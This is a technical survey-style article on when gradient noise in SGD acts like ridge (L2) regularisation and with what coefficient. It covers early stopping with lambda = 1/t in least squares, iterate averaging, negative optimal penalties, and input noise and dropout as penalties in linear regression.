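# Implicit L2 regularisation from gradient noise: when noisy training matches ridge-regularised gradient flow, and with what coefficient

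## What it means for noisy training to match ridge-regularised gradient flow

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training neural networks. A model's adjustable numbers, its weights, form a vector θ, and a loss L(θ) measures how badly the model fits its training data. Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and steps the opposite way, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a full pass over the data, which is slow when the dataset is large, so SGD estimates it from a random batch of B examples. The estimate equals the exact gradient on average but differs from it at any single step, and this difference is the gradient noise.

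Regularisation is anything that steers training towards some solutions rather than others, usually to improve predictions on new data. Grosse (2022), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, distinguishes explicit regularisation, which imposes a penalty on the weights, from implicit regularisation, where the training dynamics lead to certain minima. The most familiar explicit penalty is the squared length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖², which turns linear regression into ridge regression. SGD contains no such term, but in some models its noise shrinks the weights much as the penalty would, and we can then ask what size of penalty the noise corresponds to.

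The question matters most in overparameterised models, which have more weights than they need to fit the data and so have many solutions with zero loss. In linear regression with more weights than examples, for instance, some directions in weight space don't affect any prediction on the training set. The gradient has no component along these directions, so the part of θ that lies along them keeps its initial value. Even a weak ridge penalty gradually shrinks that part to zero. Both solutions fit the training data (the penalised one almost exactly), but their predictions on new inputs can be quite different.

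Researchers disagree about whether noise has a comparable effect in practice. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews both sides. Pesme and colleagues showed that noise favours sparse solutions in one simple class of networks. But when Vyas and colleagues trained image and language networks with high noise and switched to low noise partway, the networks reached the same solution as with low noise throughout.

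### The flows, and a convention for λ

Let the step size go to zero while counting time as t = η × (number of steps). The jagged path of gradient descent becomes a smooth curve, gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss adds its gradient, λθ, and gives ridge-regularised gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ.

The extra term pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. For least squares, with n examples in the rows of a matrix X and targets y, the loss is (1/2n)‖y − Xθ‖² and the regularised flow converges to the ridge solution (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this convergence and shows that, as λ → 0, the ridge solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

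Noise needs a flow of its own. One unit of time holds 1/η steps, and each step adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradient from a single example. Over one unit of time that comes to ηΣ/B. Stochastic gradient flow builds this into a stochastic differential equation:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (ηΣ(θ)/B)^½ dW,

where dW stands for independent Gaussian kicks of variance dt. Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, stress that this equation is an approximation to SGD at a given η and not its limit as η vanishes. They do show that for least squares, once one chops the equation back into steps of size η, its mean and covariance equal those of SGD at every step.

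The dependence of Σ on θ often matters, though it is easy to leave out. Ali and colleagues give an example with one weight and all targets equal to zero. The noise is proportional to the weight, so SGD settles at zero with probability one, whereas a model with constant noise keeps fluctuating around zero.

Papers write the penalty in different ways, and misreading the convention can make the coefficient wrong by a factor of 2 or n. We define λ by the regularised flow above, with a factor of ½ in both the squared loss and the penalty. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same convention for deep networks, where a penalty (γ/2)‖A‖² on the matrix A of all the weights adds −γA to the flow. Other forms convert as follows.

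| What a paper writes, with coefficient λ′ | Value of λ |
|---|---|
| Loss with the factor ½, penalty λ′‖θ‖² | 2λ′ |
| Loss without the factor ½, penalty (λ′/2)‖θ‖² | λ′/2 |
| Summed loss ‖y − Xθ‖², penalty λ′‖θ‖² | λ′/n |
| Weights shrink by a fraction λ′ at each step | λ′/η |

The last row most often causes trouble. For instance, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) writes gradient flow as dw/dt = −η∇L, so one unit of time is one step. Dividing a shrinkage rate in such a flow by η gives λ. With η = 0.01, weights that shrink by one part in ten thousand per step have λ = 0.01.

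### Three kinds of match

The strictest kind of match is between the mean path of SGD and the regularised flow. Let m(t) be the average of the weights at time t over many SGD runs that start from the same point but use different random batches. If a single λ makes m(t) agree with the regularised flow at all times, the noise acts on average as a ridge penalty.

Mean-path results also exist for penalties other than ridge. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved that when SGD visits every example once per epoch and η is small, the mean iterate after an epoch lies close to gradient flow on a modified loss. This loss is the original plus η/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients, so the noise produces a penalty on gradients rather than weights. When the model fits every example exactly, all the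 minibatch gradients are zero, so the penalty is at its minimum and the global minima do not move. A ridge penalty would move every one of them except θ = 0. The proof also requires η times the number of batches per epoch to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

An end-point match is less demanding, since it compares only where training settles. (With a constant step size SGD usually keeps moving, and the end point then means the average of the distribution it settles into.) The end points can match when the paths don't, as Corlouer and colleagues found in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no non-linearity between them. They assumed that the layers stay balanced in size and aligned with the task. They show that without noise in the training targets, SGD ends at the same solution as plain gradient flow, so the end point gives λ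 = 0, but SGD takes longer to learn each component of the task.

The weakest kind of match is in prediction error alone. Two weight vectors on opposite sides of the true weights can be far apart and have the same error, so equal errors do not show that noisy training has reproduced the ridge solution. Ali and colleagues therefore prove separate bounds on the error relative to ridge and on the distance between the noisy-training and ridge coefficients.

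Noisy training can match the ridge path on average and still have a larger expected error. Its expected squared error is the squared error of the mean path plus the variance of single runs around that mean. Noise adds to this variance even if the mean lies exactly on the ridge path, and the variance matters in practice because anyone who trains a model once gets a single run, not the mean.

### The average of what?

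The λ that matches noisy training "on average" depends on which average is used. Suppose that each step multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, so the mean weight never changes, which gives λ = 0. But the logarithm of the weight falls by about 0.005 per step on average, which gives λ = 0.005/η. After 1,000 steps, a typical run has less than 1% of its starting weight, yet the root-mean-square weight has grown about 145-fold because a few runs have become enormous. The one-weight example of Ali and colleagues has the same multiplicative kind of noise, on top of the ordinary pull of the gradient.

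Measuring the network's average output can give yet another coefficient. If a model's output is the product uv of two weights, its average is the product of the average weights plus the covariance of u and v, so the average output can shrink even when neither average weight does. Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling*, work through a related case for models such as logistic regression, which uses a nonlinear function to turn a linear score into a probability. Averaging the weights along an SGD run and then predicting leads to a different limit from averaging the predictions. For least squares the two limits coincide, because the prediction is linear in the weights. An effective coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average it came from.

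### Why zero-mean noise leaves the mean alone on a quadratic loss

Take the simplest loss with a minimum, L(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*). Here θ* is the minimum and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is constant for a quadratic. The gradient is H(θ − θ*), a linear function of θ. One step of SGD with noise ξ is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η[H(θₖ − θ*) + ξₖ].

Let ξₖ be independent of the weights, with mean zero, and average both sides over all runs. The noise drops out. Because the gradient is linear, its average over runs is simply the gradient at the average weight, and so

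mₖ₊₁ = mₖ − ηH(mₖ − θ*).

The mean path follows gradient descent with no noise and no penalty, so it gives λ = 0 however large the noise variance is, provided η is small enough for training to be stable. The noise affects only the spread of the runs. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, prove the matching result for the end point, which is that on a quadratic loss the distribution SGD settles into has its mean exactly at θ*.

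The argument does not need full independence. The size of the noise may depend on the weights, as it does with minibatches in least squares, as long as the noise averages zero at every θ and is drawn afresh at each step. Fresh draws matter even on a quadratic. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) shows that when data arrive in a correlated stream, the mean generally settles away from θ* by an amount proportional to the step size. Shuffling also breaks this condition, because a batch already used cannot come up again in the same epoch. The calculation by Smith and colleagues accounts for those correlations.

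With fresh noise, then, any similarity between SGD and ridge on least squares comes from when training stops rather than from the noise. Paquette and Adlam (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, prove that on high-dimensional convex quadratics SGD noise worsens performance on new data, and conclude that it provides no implicit regularisation in that setting.

### What changes when the loss is not quadratic

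Write the weights of one run as θ = m + δ, where m is the mean and δ the fluctuation, with average zero and covariance C. A Taylor expansion of the gradient around m gives

∇L(m + δ) = ∇L(m) + H(m)δ + ½∇[δᵀH(m)δ] + higher-order terms,

where the ∇ in the third term differentiates H with respect to m and treats δ as fixed. Now average over runs. The second term vanishes, because δ averages to zero. The third does not, because it contains products of fluctuations, whose average is C:

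E∇L(θ) ≈ ∇L(m) + ½∇tr(H(m)C).

The trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr(HC) is the total curvature, with each direction scaled by how much the weights fluctuate along it. The mean therefore moves as if descending L + ½tr(HC), and the noise pushes it towards places where the loss curves less. On a quadratic loss, H is constant and its derivative is zero, so this reduces to the linear argument.

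C must be held fixed while differentiating, as a one-dimensional example shows. If the curvature is h and the gradient noise has constant variance q, the fluctuations settle at C ≈ ηq/(2h). The product hC is then about ηq/2 everywhere, so differentiating the whole product would wrongly give zero force. The actual force on the mean is ½C times h′, the slope of h. Setting the averaged gradient to zero puts the resting point about ηq|h′|/(4h²) from the minimum, on the flatter side. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with curvature bounded away from zero), Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that the mean shifts by an amount proportional to η, while individual iterates fluctuate over a much larger distance, proportional to √η.

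A push towards low curvature acts as a ridge penalty only if tr(HC) grows like ‖θ‖², which it does in some models. One example is the two-weight model uv with loss ½(uv − y)², whose second derivatives are v² with respect to u and u² with respect to v. If both weights fluctuate independently with variance c, the extra term is (c/2)(u² + v²), which is a ridge penalty with λ = c. Fluctuations in real SGD are rarely this even and rarely stay constant during training, and much of the work of analysing a particular model is finding C.

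*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives the averaged gradient and an equation for how C evolves, and tests them against large groups of SGD runs. In a two-layer linear network with eight weights, the equations predicted the average loss curve of 800 runs much better than gradient flow did at large η and small B. In the noisiest settings, the extra term came within a factor of ten of the loss. For a small non-linear network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the predicted mean over 200 steps matched the average of 256 runs to within sampling error. Setting C to zero made the prediction worse, and more so for smaller batches. The expansion keeps only the mean and the covariance, so it breaks down when the noise is strong enough to give the runs a heavy-tailed distribution.

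The same formula holds when the fluctuations are not random. Cohen and colleagues derived it informally for full-batch gradient descent at step sizes so large that the weights bounce from side to side across a valley, using averages over time instead of averages over runs. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since identified a regime of very narrow valleys in which the averaged path is the formal limit of gradient descent.

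### Two routes to a penalty

So far, the noise has had zero mean at each step, and the penalty has arisen because fluctuations accumulated in the weights and the curvature varied from place to place. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) studies this mechanism. With fresh noise on the training targets, SGD follows gradient descent on a loss L + λR, where R is an implicit regulariser that favours flat minima. We therefore can't treat λ as a ridge coefficient without first working out R for the given model.

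Noise can also alter the expected gradient directly. Suppose each step evaluates the gradient at θ + ε, where ε is a fresh random perturbation with covariance S that is discarded after the step. The Taylor expansion applies again, with S in place of C, and the average gradient at θ is now ∇L(θ) + ½∇tr(H(θ)S). This effect is present from the first step, and whoever runs the training sets its strength. Noise on the inputs of a linear regression also changes the expected gradient, even though the loss is quadratic in the weights. The penalty need not be a squared norm. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) derives penalties based on sums of absolute values, or of a matrix's singular values, from small perturbations of simple models.

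A third possibility is that an analysis inadvertently assumes the penalty in its noise model. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) states that small background noise naturally provides L2 regularisation, and models that noise as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines random kicks with a linear pull towards a centre. When the centre is zero, the pull is itself the ridge term −λθ, and the kicks do not contribute to it.

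Experiments can distinguish a penalty caused by accumulated fluctuations from one in the expected gradient. One test is to reduce the step size η. When fluctuations build up from fresh noise in a stable valley, C is proportional to η for small steps, so their penalty fades as η goes to zero, while a penalty in the expected gradient remains. Another test keeps the step size fixed and reduces the noise. Grosse describes how Wei, Kakade and Ma did this for dropout, which switches off random units during training. They averaged each gradient over K independent dropout patterns, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but reduces the variance from dropout in proportion to 1/K. Any regularisation that remains at large K therefore comes from the expected gradient, and the part that disappears came from the noise.

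## Least squares with minibatch noise, where the coefficient comes from the stopping time

In linear regression, the mean path of SGD is the path of noise-free training, so minibatch noise cannot create a ridge penalty. Yet Ali and colleagues showed that, throughout training, the weights of SGD stopped at time t are close to the ridge solution with λ = 1/t. This λ comes from the stopping time, because weights that start at zero and have had little time to grow are still small, with or without noise.

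### From training time to λ

Ali and colleagues run SGD with a constant step size from θ = 0 and draw each batch with replacement. Write H = XᵀX/n for the Hessian of the loss. Stochastic gradient flow is then

dθ = (1/n)Xᵀ(y − Xθ) dt + Q(θ)^½ dW,

with Q(θ) = ηΣ(θ)/B as before. Because the drift is linear in θ, the solution splits into two parts:

θ(t) = θ_gf(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−τ)H) Q(θ(τ))^½ dW(τ).

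The first part is gradient flow. The second is the sum of all the gradient noise so far. Each contribution to this sum decays over time, quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. The noise has mean zero, so the mean of θ(t) is exactly gradient flow, whatever the batch size.

We still have to compare gradient flow with ridge, which we can do separately along each eigenvector of H. Along an eigenvector with curvature s, gradient flow has moved the weight a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the way from zero to its least-squares value by time t. The ridge solution is a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way there, which equals st/(1 + st) when λ = 1/t.

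| st | Gradient flow, 1 − e^(−st) | Ridge with λ = 1/t, st/(1 + st) | λt that would match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.0005 |

The two fractions agree when st is small, and both approach 1 when it is large. In between, the gradient flow fraction is larger, by at most a factor of 1.2985, near st = 1.79. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for λ gives the last column, λ = s/(e^(st) − 1). This effective coefficient varies by direction, from close to 1/t in flat directions to almost zero in steep ones, so no single λ reproduces the whole weight vector.

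The time t is the step size η times the number of steps, and λ = 1/t. With η = 0.01, λ is 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. At 1,000 steps, the parameters have barely moved along directions with curvature well below 0.1 and have nearly converged along those with curvature well above it. (Ali and colleagues use the same convention for λ as we do.) The rule does not involve the batch size. For a fixed number of steps, a larger η gives a smaller λ, whereas a penalty caused by accumulated fluctuations would grow with η.

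Ridge-regularised gradient flow with a fixed λ settles at one ridge solution, whereas SGD passes near a series of ridge solutions with ever smaller λ, so the regularisation fades if training continues. From a nonzero θ₀, gradient flow at time t retains a fraction e^(−st) of θ₀ in each direction, so early stopping pulls the weights towards θ₀ and corresponds to a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖². It shrinks the weights towards zero only when θ₀ = 0.

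*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for every smooth convex loss, though the match is much looser than for least squares. The gradient descent path and the path of L2-regularised solutions differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Like the least-squares result, this one doesn't require noise.

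### Averaging over stopping times gives ridge exactly

The mismatch in the table disappears if we average over stopping times. Suppose that training stops at a random moment, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/λ. The average fraction learned in a direction of curvature s is then

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt)(1 − e^(−st)) dt = s/(s + λ),

which is the ridge fraction, for every s at once. The ridge solution is therefore an average of early-stopped solutions with a typical stopping time of 1/λ, which helps to explain why stopping at exactly t = 1/λ comes so close.

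Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, turned this idea into a method. They run unpenalised SGD, store the iterates, and average them with weights proportional to (1 − ηλ)^k for the k-th step, so the early iterates get the most weight. As the run gets longer, the expected average converges to the ridge solution, up to a scale factor within about ηλ of 1. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, each iterate gets 0.1% less weight than the one before, and the weighted mean step is about 1,000, as the conversion above suggests. One stored run can be reused for many values of λ, because only the averaging weights change.

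The noise doesn't help here, because applying the same averaging weights to noise-free gradient descent would give the same expected result without the minibatch variance. Neu and Rosasco's error bound has a variance term proportional to 1/n + ηλ/2, while the corresponding term for SGD with an explicit penalty has only 1/n. The extra ηλ/2 arises because the average relies on a limited number of early iterates, and more data cannot reduce it. In the example it equals 0.0005, the same as 1/n at n = 2,000. A large λ can even increase the variance, which an explicit ridge penalty never does. Neu and Rosasco recommend λ of order 1/(ηn), which keeps the extra term comparable to 1/n.

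Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*, extended the method to changing step sizes, accelerated and preconditioned variants of SGD, and general strongly convex losses. They noted that agreement in expectation does not guarantee that the average from a single run is near the ridge solution. Their bound on the deviation does not shrink to zero as the run gets longer, although the deviation in their experiments was too small to spoil the effect.

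### What the noise adds to the error

Ali and colleagues measure error as the expected squared distance between the learned and true weights. They assume the targets come from a linear model plus random label errors that stay fixed during training. The error then has a bias part, from true signal not yet learned, and a variance part, from fitting the label errors.

Without minibatch noise, both parts follow from the shrinkage fractions. Gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−st) of the signal unlearned, which is always less than ridge's 1/(1 + st), so its bias is never larger. Its variance grows with the square of the learned fraction and can therefore be at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.686 times that of ridge. Minibatch noise contributes a third term:

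error of SGD at time t ≤ (bias of ridge)² + 1.6862 × (variance of ridge) + η(n/B) Σᵢ νᵢ(t).

The sum runs over all directions, and each νᵢ(t) has two terms. The first rises from zero and then decays, because the gradients and their noise shrink as the model fits the data. The second grows to a plateau, because SGD with a constant step size keeps fluctuating around the least-squares solution, and is zero when the model can fit every example exactly. Both terms are nonnegative, and a smaller step or a larger batch reduces them.

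Ali and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 500 correlated features and batches of 20. They used the bound above as the error of stochastic gradient flow and calculated SGD's error separately. When the stopping time and the ridge λ were each chosen to balance bias and variance, the ratio of stochastic gradient flow's error to ridge's was 1.0032. At the worst point along the path, the ratio to ridge was 2.5614 for stochastic gradient flow and 1.7214 for SGD. The SGD ratio is slightly above 1.6862, the upper limit for noise-free gradient flow. The proof requires small steps, so the step size was only about 0.000225, and reaching λ = 0.1 would take some 44,000 steps. Ali and colleagues report that the methods differ more with larger steps and smaller batches.

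Paquette and Adlam prove that the noise only harms predictions on new data, a question the bound leaves open. Their proof starts from Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The mean of the noisy process is gradient flow, so if the error on new data is a convex function of the weights, its average over noisy runs is at least the error of gradient flow. This holds even if the new data come from a different distribution.

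Applying this to SGD requires a diffusion that tracks SGD closely enough. Paquette and Adlam use one whose noise variance is proportional to the current training loss. They prove that its training and test errors match those of SGD when the number of weights is large, without requiring small steps. The extra test error from the noise is then an integral over the past training loss, weighted by how much of the noise from each moment remains. Every contribution is non-negative, so if gradient flow overfits, SGD does too.

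The extra error from minibatch noise is often small. It disappears when the step size decays to zero slowly enough for training to finish. With a constant step size, it settles at a value proportional to η times the final training loss, which is zero for a model that interpolates. In *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) obtain the same decomposition into a gradient-flow term and a noise term that scales with η/B. They extend it to models that apply a fixed random projection to the inputs before the trainable weights.

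The diffusion matters in such calculations. Nishiyama and Imaizumi study the stochastic gradient flow of Ali and colleagues as the numbers of examples and weights grow together, in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026). For linear regression they recover the equations of Paquette and Adlam, but they note that the flow and SGD do not match exactly in this limit. They expect close agreement only when η/B is small, and their simulations support this.

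### Implicit conditioning

Even if noise only adds error, SGD might still give better test results in an experiment because it trains faster, an effect Paquette and Adlam call implicit conditioning. They compare it with full-batch gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The number of passes through the data that the full-batch method needs grows with √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For SGD it grows with κ̄, the ratio of the average curvature (the sum of the curvatures divided by the number of examples) to the smallest. The quotient κ̄/√κ is roughly the number of passes SGD needs for each pass of the full-batch method.

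Suppose there are 10,000 examples and 10,000 directions, ten of which have curvature 10,000 and the rest curvature 1. Then κ = 10,000 and κ̄ ≈ 11, so the quotient is 0.11 and SGD needs about a ninth as many passes as the full-batch method. The quotient is small because a few very steep directions raise the maximum curvature much more than the average. If instead half the directions have curvature 100 and half have curvature 1, the quotient is about 5 and SGD needs about five times as many passes. The standard image datasets that Paquette and Adlam tested are mostly like the first case.

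This complicates experiments on implicit regularisation. In the first example, one pass of SGD covers about 450 times as much training time t as one step of plain gradient descent at its largest stable step size. After the same number of passes, the two methods therefore have very different values of λ = 1/t, and that difference alone may explain a gap in test error. Paquette and Adlam point out that any real experiment has a finite compute budget, so SGD may reach a lower test error simply because it has got further in training.

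### SGD against ridge on new data

The factor of 1.6862 applies to errors in the weights, whatever the true weights are. For predictions on new inputs, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani had proved it only by assuming that the true weights have no preferred direction. Wu and colleagues prove without that assumption that, for every λ, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant times the prediction error of ridge. The stopping time is t = 1/λ, except where ridge fails to learn anything useful, and there it is enough not to train at all. The constant may exceed 1.6862, and the proof requires inputs with light tails and a bounded ratio of signal to label noise.

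The reverse isn't true, and the table of shrinkage fractions indicates why. At st = 10, ridge leaves 9% of the signal unlearned and gradient flow leaves 0.005%. If most of the signal lies in steep directions, ridge can remove this bias only by lowering λ, which also makes it fit more label noise in the flat directions.

For SGD, most comparisons with ridge use a single pass, with a new example at every step. This changes what the mean path follows. Since no example repeats, the average gradient is that of the expected loss on new data and not of the loss on the training set. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, study this version with a constant step size and average the second half of the iterates. (Their λ is n times ours.)

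Zou and colleagues begin with inputs that have a single active feature, equal to 1, which makes the connection to early stopping easy to see. If a feature appears k times and the labels are exact, the last iterate of SGD recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^k of its weight. Ridge with a penalty λ′ on the summed loss recovers k/(k + λ′). These are the same two shrinkage curves as before, with k in place of time. For data of this kind, they prove that well-tuned SGD needs no more examples than ridge to match its error up to a constant. In some cases where SGD needs N examples, ridge needs about N²/log²N, up to a constant, which is about 1.2 million when N is 10,000.

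With Gaussian inputs, SGD may need more data than ridge, by a factor that depends on how evenly the inputs vary across directions. The factor is logarithmic if the variance of the i-th direction falls no faster than 1/i. If the variance falls as 1/i², the number of examples that guarantees SGD will match ridge grows roughly as the square of the number ridge uses.

Wu and colleagues worked out which method performs best in this second type of problem. The entries below are for variances that fall as 1/i², and each gives the exponent α when the worst-case error falls as n^(−α), ignoring logarithms. The number r measures how strongly the true weights concentrate in the high-variance directions.

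| r | Ridge | One-pass SGD | Gradient descent, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

SGD does worse at r = 0.1 because much of the signal lies in directions that take longer to learn than a single pass allows. In terms of λ, one pass cannot get below order log(n)/n, whereas gradient descent can reuse the data for any number of steps. Ridge does worse at r = 2 because of its bias in steep directions. In all these problems, early-stopped gradient descent does at least as well as SGD, up to a constant, so the noise gives no advantage there.

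*Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (Kahalé, 2026) drops the assumption of Gaussian inputs but adds an explicit penalty during the first third of training. SGD then continues without the penalty, and the method averages the iterates of the last third. For any ridge coefficient of order 1/n or larger, the resulting error is at most of order log²n times that of ridge. The proof requires an explicit penalty of at least log(m)/(ηm), where m is the number of steps in the first third. This is log(m) times 1/t, where t = ηm is the training time of that phase, so the penalty must be stronger than the one early stopping would supply.

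### When the best penalty is negative

In one example from Wu and colleagues, single-pass SGD beats gradient descent. All the signal lies in one direction, where the inputs have variance n^(−0.9), and at least n² further directions carry no signal and each have a tiny variance. Gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2) whatever its stopping time, while the error of SGD falls as log(n)/n. This is true even when the labels contain no errors.

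There are so many useless directions that each training example has its own nearly unique pattern in them, and gradient descent can use these patterns to fit part of every label. That leaves less for the informative weight to fit. On new data the effect is the same as a ridge penalty of about 1/n, which is the total variance of the useless directions divided by n. This penalty comes from the data, not from noise or early stopping. Single-pass SGD avoids it because its mean path follows the expected loss, in which the useless directions are uncorrelated with the labels.

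If the data already shrink the informative weight too much, the best explicit penalty may be negative. Wu and colleagues cite work by Tsigler and Bartlett in which ridge with a negative coefficient beats ordinary least squares. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a simple case with one training example, labelled 1, whose squared length is 1,000 along the informative direction and 50,000 along all the others combined. On new inputs, always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits the example gives 0.96. One SGD step with η ≈ 0.00095 gives an error of 0.048, even though it predicts about 48.6 for the training example instead of 1.

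The ridge coefficient that yields the same weights is λ ≈ −50,000. The rule λ = 1/t would give about +1,050, which is wrong in both size and sign. The rule fails because the step is far too large for SGD to approximate gradient flow. SGD works here only because it never reuses an example. With this step size, the error on an example would grow nearly 50-fold each time it was reused.

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, reach a negative coefficient in another way. They analyse SGD in discrete time with unlimited data, exact labels and an explicit weight decay λ, and prove that for some step sizes and batch sizes the λ with the lowest test loss is negative. They interpret this as negative decay compensating for a large step size, which already regularises the model too much.

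Their formulas suggest a different explanation, at least for this model. Every term in the test loss contains the square of the weight decay, so with λ = 0 the test loss is exactly zero whenever training is stable. A negative λ can be best only if training without decay diverges. With one Gaussian input of variance a, the formula gives the stability condition

η(K + 2a²/(BK)) < 2, where K = a + λ.

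For B = 32 and ηa = 2, the left side is 2.125 at λ = 0, so the weights diverge. They are stable only for λ between about −0.93a and −0.07a. Negative decay can stabilise the large step because it lowers the total curvature K. Without decay, the fixed point of the mean path is still the true weight, so nothing in this model shrinks the mean as a ridge penalty would.

Ziyin and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on MNIST, with a step size of 1.5 and batches of 32, and found the best performance at a negative weight decay. The loss is not quadratic, so the stability argument may not apply. Negative decay also makes weights grow faster, which could offset the shrinkage from early stopping. Distinguishing this from an effect of the noise would require repeating the experiment with full batches and the same training time.

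## Noisy inputs and dropout in linear regression

In linear regression, noise on the inputs adds an exact ridge penalty to the mean path, even when the noise has mean zero. Each input enters the gradient twice, once in the prediction and once as the factor that multiplies the prediction error, so the gradient contains the square of the noise, which has a positive average. Minibatch noise leaves the mean path unchanged because it averages to zero in the gradient.

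### Why input noise gives ridge

At each step, add to every entry of X an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ², and discard it after the step. If Z is the matrix of these numbers, the gradient is

(1/n)(X + Z)ᵀ[(X + Z)θ − y].

Now multiply out and average over Z. The terms with a single Z vanish, which leaves the ordinary gradient plus the average of ZᵀZθ/n. Each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is a sum of n squares and averages nσ², while the off-diagonal entries average zero. The expected gradient is therefore

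∇L(θ) + σ²θ,

which is the gradient of the ridge loss with λ = σ². It is linear in θ, and the noise is independent of the current weights, so averaging over runs gives

mₖ₊₁ = mₖ − η[∇L(mₖ) + σ²mₖ].

The mean path is exactly gradient descent on the ridge loss, at every step and for any noise variance. Unlike the λ = 1/t of early stopping, the ridge coefficient doesn't shrink as training continues, and it doesn't depend on the step size.

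For example, suppose there is one weight and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, and σ² = 0.25. The ridge loss is ½(1 − θ)² + ½(0.25)θ², which is minimised at θ = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If θ starts at zero, its mean after k steps is 0.8[1 − (1 − 1.25η)ᵏ], which converges to 0.8 for any η below 1.6. Single runs keep fluctuating, and for Gaussian noise their variance converges to 0.17η/(2.5 − 2.6875η) if η is below about 0.93.

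| Step size η | Limit of the mean | Standard deviation of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.8 | Grows without limit |

With η = 1, the mean still converges quickly, but the variance grows by about 19% per step. As η goes to zero, the variance disappears but the penalty remains, so each run follows the ridge-regularised flow.

In directions that the training data leave undetermined, each step multiplies the mean weights by 1 − ησ². Hanin and Sun (2020), in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, use this shrinkage to reach, from any initialisation, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. They let both η and σ² shrink to zero during training. The sum of ησ² over all steps must be infinite so that nothing of the starting value remains in these directions, and the sum of η²σ² must be finite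 so that the random fluctuations die out. With the best schedules their theorem covers, the distance to this solution falls slowly, roughly as k^(−1/3) after k steps.

### Bishop's result for general networks

The equivalence is usually credited to Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the size or roughness of a solution, and ridge is its simplest form. Bishop expanded the squared-error loss of a general network f(x) for small input noise, which adds two terms to the loss. The first is σ²/2 times the average squared slope of the output with respect to the inputs. The second multiplies the prediction error by the second derivative of the output, and can be negative.

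Bishop showed that the second term vanishes at the minimum, to first order in σ², if the network is flexible enough to fit the average target at every input. Individual errors can be large as long as their average at each input is small. This argument assumes a large dataset. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) drops the same term because the network fits its training points almost exactly.

In a linear model, the output's second derivative with respect to the inputs is zero and its slopes are the weights, so the penalty from input noise is exactly (σ²/2)‖θ‖², however large the noise. In a non-linear network, the same noise penalises the output's slopes rather than the weights directly, so Bishop's general result doesn't imply that input noise acts as weight decay in deep networks.

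### Dropout penalises each feature differently

Dropout applied to linear regression switches off input features. At each step it keeps each feature with probability p and sets the rest to zero. The prediction for example i is then a random sum with mean p Σⱼ xᵢⱼθⱼ and variance p(1 − p) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²θⱼ². Since the expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance, the average loss is

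(1/2n)‖y − pXθ‖² + (p(1 − p)/2n) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖²θⱼ²,

where ‖xⱼ‖² is the squared norm of feature j, summed over the n examples.

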